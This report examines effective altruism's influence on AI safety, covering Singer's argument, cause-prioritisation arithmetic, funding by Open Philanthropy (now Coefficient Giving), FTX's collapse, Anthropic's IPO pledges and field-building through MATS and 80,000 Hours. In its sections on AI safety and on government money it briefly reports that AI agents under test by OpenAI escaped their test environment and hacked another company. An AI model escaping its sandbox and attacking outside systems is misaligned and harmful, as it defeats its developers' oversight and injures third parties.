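# Effective altruism's influence on AI safety, the backlash against it, and the case for and against slowing frontier AI

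## What effective altruism is and how it came to AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good, counting everyone's interests impartially. It started with philosophers and charity analysts who focused mainly on global poverty. By the end of 2026 it was involved in a dispute over artificial intelligence. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published his second essay in three months on slowing AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026).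 President Trump calls the danger a hoax, and his officials blame effective altruists for the alarm. The Defense Department began using the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X the week after Amodei's first essay, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

People in this dispute confuse the question of who promoted the idea of slowing AI with the question of whether the idea is right. Proof that a small network promoted it, or that the network meant well, would not establish whether AI should be slowed.

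### From a drowning child to charity research

The argument behind effective altruism is decades older than the movement's name. In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, and rich countries had sent only a fraction of what they needed. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) assumed that death from hunger is bad and argued that if people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it. He also offered a weaker version, which asks for the sacrifice only when the giver loses nothing morally significant. He gave the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is trivial compared with the child's death.

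Few people dispute that the man at the pond should save the child, but the principle's wider implications are harder to accept. Neither version of it mentions distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Neither mentions other people who could help, and Singer defended this by arguing that nobody would excuse the man at the pond because other bystanders were also doing nothing. He granted that people often know better how to help someone nearby, but he held that relief organisations with observers on the spot had mostly removed that reason for favouring people nearby. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that it is wrong to buy new clothes merely to look well-dressed when the money could feed a starving person. He answered the objection that hardly anyone judges this way by saying that people's actual judgements do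 not show what they ought to do.

The essay deals much more with whether to give than with where. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, took up the question of where. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance tried in their spare time to learn which charities achieved anything, but the private foundations they asked refused to share their findings. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs and started GiveWell with $300,000 from former coworkers. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman said in an AFP explainer carried by The Standard that charity ratings at the time focused on overheads and executive pay. GiveWell instead examined how much good a charity's work did.

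In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income. In a 2026 newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer remembered talking to the small group of Oxford students behind it. His 1972 essay had influenced them, and they had found that some charities do hundreds of times more good than others. Someone who gives 1 percent of her income to a charity a hundred times better than an ordinary one does ten times as much good as if she gave 10 percent to the ordinary one. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises on careers, set up a joint umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name.

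GiveWell was changing its method at about the same time. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, described its approach from 2007 to 2011 as passive, which meant finding the best existing organisations and giving them money without conditions. A new arm, GiveWell Labs, then looked more widely. It later became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. A donor who looks beyond charities with a track record needs another way to compare causes, especially when the cause is preventing a disaster that has never happened.

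### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare causes by three properties. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already gets, which matters because early money in a field usually achieves more than later money. The three can be multiplied to estimate how much good the next dollar would do. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, gave pandemic prevention as a typical cause the movement favours on these grounds.

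One option for a donor with $10 million is to give to the health charities that GiveWell recommends. Singer's column cites GiveWell's estimate that some $2.6 billion in donations will save about 340,000 lives, or roughly $7,600 a life. At that price the donor would save about 1,300 people, though an average over past giving is only a rough guide to the next $10 million. For this example, the 1,300 lives count as certain.

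The other option is to work on preventing a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. All the numbers for this option are invented.

- Scale: 8 billion × 1/1,000 = 8 million expected deaths.
- Neglectedness: the world spends $100 million on prevention, so $10 million is a 10 percent increase.
- Tractability: each 1 percent increase in spending removes 0.01 percent of the risk, so a 10 percent increase removes 0.1 percent of it.

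The donor's money then saves 8 million × 0.001 = 8,000 lives in expectation, six times what the health charities offer, even though it will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone lives or dies. The ranking is easy to upset, though:

| Assumptions about the catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $10 million | Compared with 1,300 lives |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8,000 | About 6 times as many |
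| The world already spends $10 billion | 80 | About one-sixteenth as many |
| The chance is one in 10,000 | 800 | About three-fifths as many |
| Extinction would also prevent 8 trillion future lives | 8 million | About 6,000 times as many |

If the calculation counts only living people, preventing the catastrophe takes priority as long as its probability is above about one in 6,000. Including future people lowers that threshold to about one in six million, a risk nobody can tell from zero. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in the Hindustan Times, identifies this weakness, noting that the margins of error in such calculations are huge and that extinction is so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today.

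The objection is strong against very small probabilities but weaker when the estimate is large. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If the risk is anywhere near that high, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify the work, and the dispute is then about whether one in ten is a sensible estimate. Whether the probability is large or small, the tractability figure remains uncertain, because there is no record of averted extinctions from which to calculate how much each dollar reduces the risk.

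### Longtermists and rationalists

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists treat time roughly as Singer treated distance, counting a person's interests the same whether she lives now or in a thousand years. But someone can accept everything in Singer's essay and still reject longtermism, because the refugees in Bengal existed and were suffering, whereas the trillions of people in the last row of the table will never exist if humanity dies out. It is hard to say whether people who never exist have lost anything.

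Many effective altruists work on causes other than AI. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends the movement, told AFP that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and he called the last "the most controversial one". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepts that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But he said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more money.

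Worry about AI doesn't depend on longtermism either, because a person who expects the danger within a few years can object to it without a theory about future generations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, for example, accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

The rationalist community is a separate movement that shares many people and ideas with effective altruism. It grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and focuses on how to weigh evidence, put probabilities on beliefs and notice one's own errors. The Economist's leader describes effective altruists as having "blended" with it, but the two movements have different starting points. Singer's argument is about what people owe to strangers, and a rationalist can accept every lesson about probability without giving any money away. Many people could also follow GiveWell's advice on malaria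 without having heard of Yudkowsky.

### Ideas about AI that came before the movement

The main ideas about dangerous AI were in print before Giving What We Can existed. In the 1950s Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what people now call recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the next year he published a long treatment of how to give a self-improving AI goals that are friendly to people.

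The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper. In 2003 he gave the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and who turns the Earth into a factory for them. The machine does this because its designers gave it a goal that left people out, not out of malice, and its high intelligence does nothing to correct the goal.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003, compared the loss from delaying humanity's expansion into space with what would be lost if it never happened. He argued that, on a utilitarian count, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He published this argument for accepting long delays for the sake of safety six years before the first Giving What We Can pledge. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the students who started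 the effective altruism movement were at the same university a few years later.

Effective altruism mainly added a reason to act on these ideas ahead of others, and the means to do so. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already argued that the danger was real and the stakes enormous. The three-part test let donors compare work on that danger with buying malaria nets, and AI did well on neglectedness because very few people were working on it. Members of the movement then treated the result like any other finding about where money and careers do the most good.

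Some people needed persuading that the movement should turn to AI. Scribner notes that in the 2010s it focused on causes like malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that he had found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" and now thought he had been wrong. He also credited the movement's pioneers with getting anyone to take the issue seriously. That is probably too generous, given how much was already in print, but the movement had far more to do with making ideas about AI risk influential than with publishing them.

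### Safety, ethics, alignment and the frontier

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. It covers both deliberate misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon, and systems that act against their developers' wishes. In one such case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

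AI ethics is research on harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and it has its own community and journals. Its researchers mostly study systems already in use and the people those systems affect. AI ethics and AI safety researchers can examine the same product and worry about different things, and the two groups have often been on poor terms.

Alignment, one part of AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A perfectly aligned system could still do great harm if its user intended harm, so developers also restrict what users can ask for.

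Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A model is no longer frontier AI once better ones appear. Proposals to slow frontier AI therefore do not restrict most uses of AI.

### Who counts as EA-linked

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson. People can sign Giving What We Can's pledge, but the movement as a whole has no membership, and Robinson's Centre for Effective Altruism supports it without directing it. Outsiders can ask someone whether they are an effective altruist or infer it from the person's jobs, friends and donors, but the two methods often give different answers.

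A memo by an outside Trump adviser, which circulated in the White House in September 2026, names Amodei among the people who built the EA network. He says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said "I don't identify with that terminology" (Curi and Caputo, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). She is married to Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Such denials are weak evidence about belief, because people have had good reason to drop the EA label since 2022, whatever they think of the ideas. That year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, was later convicted of fraud.

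Critics of effective altruism can apply the label very loosely. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation, ties one campaigner to the movement partly through an account on its online forum and a talk at a 2016 conference. It ties another through a former employer and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. Such links show acquaintance with the movement, and perhaps sympathy for it, but they don't show that anyone was acting on its behalf.

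"EA-linked" here has a narrower meaning. It describes people who identify with the movement or who hold or have held a leading post in one of its organisations, and organisations that identify with the movement or get most of their funding from its donors. These ties are very different, so the report specifies which one applies each time it uses the term. Karnofsky qualifies because of the posts he held at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Being married to him or calling for slower AI development does not make someone EA-linked.

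## Who paid for AI safety research

Many AI safety organisations are linked to effective altruism (EA) only through their funding, and most of the money has come from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has publicly identified with EA. The couple started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. The people who judge projects therefore don't own the money, and this separation became important in 2024.

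*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field's earliest money to a small group of private donors. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety the same year and soon became the field's main grantmaker.

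### What Open Philanthropy gave

By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to AI safety, according to Campos and Schiff. An analysis on the rationalist forum LessWrong put the total at $336 million since 2017, or about 12 percent of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given to all causes. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an entry on a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, quotes that analysis. Both figures probably come from the same public list of grants, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

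Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is the best source for later years, with totals for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting people and setting up organisations).

| Year | Money for AI safety | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Outside estimate quoted by Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's own total |
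| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's own total |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's projection, made after August |

The 2023 figure isn't comparable with the others, because an outsider compiled it and may have counted fewer kinds of work. But the growth since 2024 is real. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

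Early recipients included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI, whose $30 million grant was disputed. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, made in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years.

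### Jaan Tallinn and the other donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and spends most of its money on reducing existential risk from AI. Its grantees include Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. For each applicant, several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do. The donor decides how far to trust each evaluator, and software then divides the money. One enthusiastic evaluator can win an applicant a grant even if the others are lukewarm, which helps odd projects that a committee would turn down.

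The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a directory on effective altruism's online forum, lists mid-2026 estimates of what each funder gives. Dividing each estimate by the total roughly gives that funder's share.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 73% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
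| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| All others | Under $30 million | Under 6% | Under $65 million | Under 4% |

Some of these numbers are much less reliable than others. The $400 million for Coefficient is the sum of public grants in two of its funds. Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million instead lowers its share to about 70 percent. Longview mostly advises other rich donors, and its 2026 figure is double the growth in its published total between January and June. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety. Some money is counted twice because the funders give to each other.

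One organisation supplied around 70 percent of the field's charitable income in 2025. Its spending has nearly tripled, but its share is falling in 2026 because other donors' giving is growing faster.

### How a grant shapes a field

In 2015 there were no degree courses in AI safety and very few employers, so whether someone entered the field could depend on a grant that covered a year's salary. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project in California that trained people for AI safety careers. The project's first full cohort had five fellows, and it now trains about 100 people at a time.

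Funders also influence which questions researchers study. Coefficient's technical team published a detailed list of research directions in 2025 and made more than 200 grants that year. Researchers who need money have a reason to choose something on the list, even if the funder doesn't pressure them. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's large, steady funding let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels at once.

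A grant can also give its recipient credibility. AI safety at first had few signals like the degrees and publications that established fields use to judge people, so other donors and job applicants could treat Open Philanthropy's approval as evidence that an unknown group was serious. A recipient can also give the field credibility. In 2026, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

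Coefficient sped up its grantmaking by requiring only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant. If powerful AI is a few years away, months of review could do more harm than an occasional bad grant. But fewer people can now catch a mistake, and because Coefficient funds most of the field, its mistakes affect more than one project.

Influence over public debate is harder to show. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and others finance the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as NBC News. The center's director says funders have no editorial control. The newspaper found that the reporters often wrote about AI's dangers, but it didn't show that a donor had changed a story.

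### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed to have found another donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna in Sam Bankman-Fried. Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that William MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried over lunch in 2012 to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job in order to donate the income. Bankman-Fried later founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

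His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. It made grants very quickly, partly by giving more than 100 people budgets to make grants on its behalf. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September its commitments had passed $160 million.

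AI was only one of the fund's causes. It gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $5 million to Ought, a company building research tools on top of language models, but it also funded work against pandemics and gave nearly $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism's activities. The $160 million therefore can't be compared directly with Open Philanthropy's AI safety totals, and the fund's share of AI safety funding in 2022 is uncertain.

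Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use billions of dollars in deposits that FTX's customers thought the exchange was keeping safe. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

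Some organisations had hired people or signed leases expecting grants that never arrived. Others had received their money and faced demands to return it. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover some payments that a company made in the two years before it failed, including those for which it got nothing of similar value in return, which makes charitable gifts easy to challenge. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries might have to raise the same sum again to repay it. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. FTX's administrators also went to court for records of the payments to the Center for AI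 Safety.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but it also paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much stricter its funding standards had to be. Grantees who had counted on two large donors now had only one, which was harder to persuade than before. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of plurality among funders, and that after FTX was gone he became fixated on the problem of being almost the only one.

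### What dependence on one donor meant in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and to stop entering new ones by default. The causes it left included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on digital minds, or whether an AI system could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore work on digital minds, but Good Ventures, their main donor, would not pay for it.

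Moskovitz was concerned much less about the money than about the time and attention each unusual grant took, since he felt responsible for it and had to defend it. He was already anxious about retaliation for his political work that year. He also thought someone who cared strongly about insects should fund insect welfare. It's hard to fault a donor for declining to fund things he doesn't believe in, but 5 percent of Good Ventures' budget could be nearly all the income of a small research area, and Open Philanthropy admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

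The decision also affected people whose grants were safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said organisations had become more cautious about what they did and said. Moskovitz acknowledged the chilling effect but said he hadn't intended it. Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had earlier declined to fund his attempts to bring in more donors, though he conceded that leaving those projects to Tallinn was reasonable.

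Good Ventures was unwilling to fund the AI policy work of some groups on the political right. Open Philanthropy's policy staff said they had referred such groups to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open again to funding research on digital minds and more right-of-centre policy work.

Coefficient has since become less dependent on Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all its causes. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of that, over twice as much as the year before, while Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied about four-fifths.

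### Government and company money

Charitable totals leave out a great deal of AI safety work. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AI companies also employ many safety researchers but don't publish comparable spending figures. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. A hypothetical hundred such people at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient gave the whole field in 2025.

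Coefficient's 70 percent is a share of charitable funding, so its share of all the money spent on AI safety must be considerably lower. Its grants still matter more than that lower share suggests for checking the companies from outside. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack another company in July 2026. A researcher on OpenAI's payroll could have done the same analysis, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust it.

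### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company, its founders and its staff have promised shares to charity, in amounts that would far exceed everything the field has received so far. Very little of this has yet reached a working charity.

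Anthropic's accounts contain the clearest evidence of a completed gift. The company recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that employees gave to charity in August, and it transferred about 28 million shares in October to settle that obligation, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). It matches gifts one for one for staff who received their offers on or after 17 May 2024. For longer-serving employees, it donates three shares for each one they give, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. At those rates, the employees' own gifts in August were worth between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion.

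| Promise | Estimated value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges not yet carried out | $23 billion | Depends on staff keeping their pledges and on the share price |
| Company match for staff pledges | $53 billion | Anthropic has reserved over 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The fund has its shares and has announced one commitment, of $200 million |
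| Founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Voluntary, with no dates or recipients |

TechCrunch's estimates for the staff, the match and the fund, as reported by UA.News, total $156 billion. The fund's estimate assumes a share price of about $95, but Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they fell below that within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders' $112 billion is based on the $83 price.

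The founders' pledges are also revocable, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* notes. Giving the money away wouldn't reduce their control much, though, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders organised, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

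The Public Benefit Fund's $200 million commitment is for studying how AI affects workers, not for AI safety. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund, unlike a charitable foundation, has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

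Employees choose their own charities, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research will do well. Torres, a former longtermist who now calls the movement a cult, describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" and expects effective altruism to receive billions of dollars. The forecast may be right, but the description is too sweeping, since the Financial Times found just over 60 current and former employees who had taken Giving What We Can's 10 percent pledge, and Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Those 60 could still matter a lot if they joined early, because early employees generally have more shares and the longest-serving get the better match on donations.

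In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 percent of the shares held by staff who had been there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky were among the sellers in another sale in April 2026. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but can hold the money for years before it goes to a charity. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe".

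Coefficient Giving is already expanding its grantees so that they can use money from new donors, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how much will come or when. Thousands of donors could make the field less dependent on one couple, but their giving will rise and fall together if most of them hold shares in the same company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI. Researchers who test these companies' models, or argue for restricting them, may soon get much of their income from people whose donations would shrink if the restrictions hurt the share price.

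### Would the work have happened anyway?

Berger credits his organisation with having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Whether it did depends on what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who gets a grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, they would probably have found her results anyway, so the grant achieved much less than her publications suggest. The disagreement over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is about the same question, because OpenAI might have raised the money elsewhere.

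Research inside the companies probably depended least on these donors. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, so it has a commercial reason to pay for at least some alignment work. Governments became much more interested in AI safety after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Before Open Philanthropy arrived, Thiel and Musk had shown that the subject could attract rich donors.

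Few independent organisations, by contrast, had anything to sell, and hardly any philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI risk when Open Philanthropy started. No funder of similar size replaced FTX, and in 2025 the next-largest funder after Coefficient moved only $60 million. Without Moskovitz and Tuna, much of this independent work would probably have started years later or stayed very small, though this is a judgement from circumstances and nobody has measured it.

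Coefficient could get better evidence by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed out, and seeing how many of those who missed out did the work anyway. FTX's collapse is also close to an experiment, because the exchange failed for reasons unrelated to the merits of the projects it had promised to fund. If most of those projects went ahead with other money, the donors mattered less than they think. Other funders probably rescued the most promising projects first, so the comparison would need some care.

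The training programme that began with the $250,000 grant reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that able and committed might have entered the field without it. Comparing its alumni with the applicants it narrowly rejected would give a better estimate of its effect. Even that comparison would measure only the effect of one more place on the programme, because the jobs the rejected applicants went on to apply for often exist thanks to the same donors.

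## Researchers, careers and government posts

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI. By 2025 over a thousand did, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, a careers guide on effective altruism's online forum. Some of that growth came from public interest in AI, but the guide credits much of it to people who set out to recruit and train newcomers. Donors who identify with effective altruism (EA) paid for much of this training. Its graduates went on to work at AI companies, model-testing organisations and government bodies.

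### From a student group to a job

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, imagine an American computer science student who is curious about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and she finds online forums about AI and how to do the most good. She decides to spend her career on AI risk and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. In her spare time she uses the forums to read papers about making those models safer. Ahmed's team considers her path close to one that many real people take.

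She would probably come across 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that helped set up the Centre for Effective Altruism. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, though for years its podcast and articles also covered many other causes. In 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and wanted to influence it before governments settled the laws. They weren't confident about the date. A later note gives AGI a higher chance of arriving in 2030–2035 than before 2030, with each below 50%.

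The charity 80,000 Hours advises people who are considering a change of career, lists openings on its job board, and has restarted its headhunting programme, which approaches people who seem promising for particular roles. It still lists jobs outside AI but is now more selective about them. It describes itself as a top entry point into the effective altruism community, so newcomers who might once have arrived thinking about malaria are now more likely to arrive thinking about AI.

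MATS, one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its 12-week programme in summer 2026 offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The mentors came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND, among others. Fellows could therefore spend three months showing their skills to a mentor whose employer was hiring. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer. The site's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, though the article is critical of the field.

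METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how closely these employers are connected. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Christiano had worked at OpenAI. As of a late 2025 article in Transformer, he was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

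Hiring through personal connections saves time. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to message someone he knows than to assess a stranger. People who expect AGI within a few years have a strong reason to hire this way, but the practice puts able applicants without connections at a disadvantage.

The route can also lead to work that makes AI more powerful. MATS listed three early alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Three is a small number, but 80,000 Hours itself says that someone working at an AI company could do a lot of accidental harm.

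Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many people do important work because of its programmes. The charity relies mostly on surveys and on case studies of people who changed their plans. It can't share much of the underlying data, because the data contains personal details or belongs to others, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

MATS says 80 percent of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, but its surveys are incomplete. Only 46 percent of alumni from the first four programmes answered the survey in utilistrutil's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). Another survey in 2025 got 123 replies, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

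### Why Ahmed's team calls it an epistemic community

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses a standard definition of an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues use a looser one, which requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge. AI safety met the looser definition years before most governments or universities recognised its expertise. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

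Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities: building a community through online forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another. A later example is the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which decided in 2025 to send more people into AI safety because of forecasts that AGI might be near. Some of those people will write papers and forum posts that will influence the next forecasts.

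Ahmed's team also argues that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand its culture to evaluate what it claims. This is useful advice for a senator listening to an expert witness, but it doesn't settle whether the witness is right, because a close-knit group with strong convictions can still make a correct forecast.

The study can show how the community recruits people and spreads ideas, but it can't show what share of AI safety researchers belong to it. It also has no comparison group, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth. Many academic fields have mentors, prizes and influential reading lists, and a similar study of economists might find much the same.

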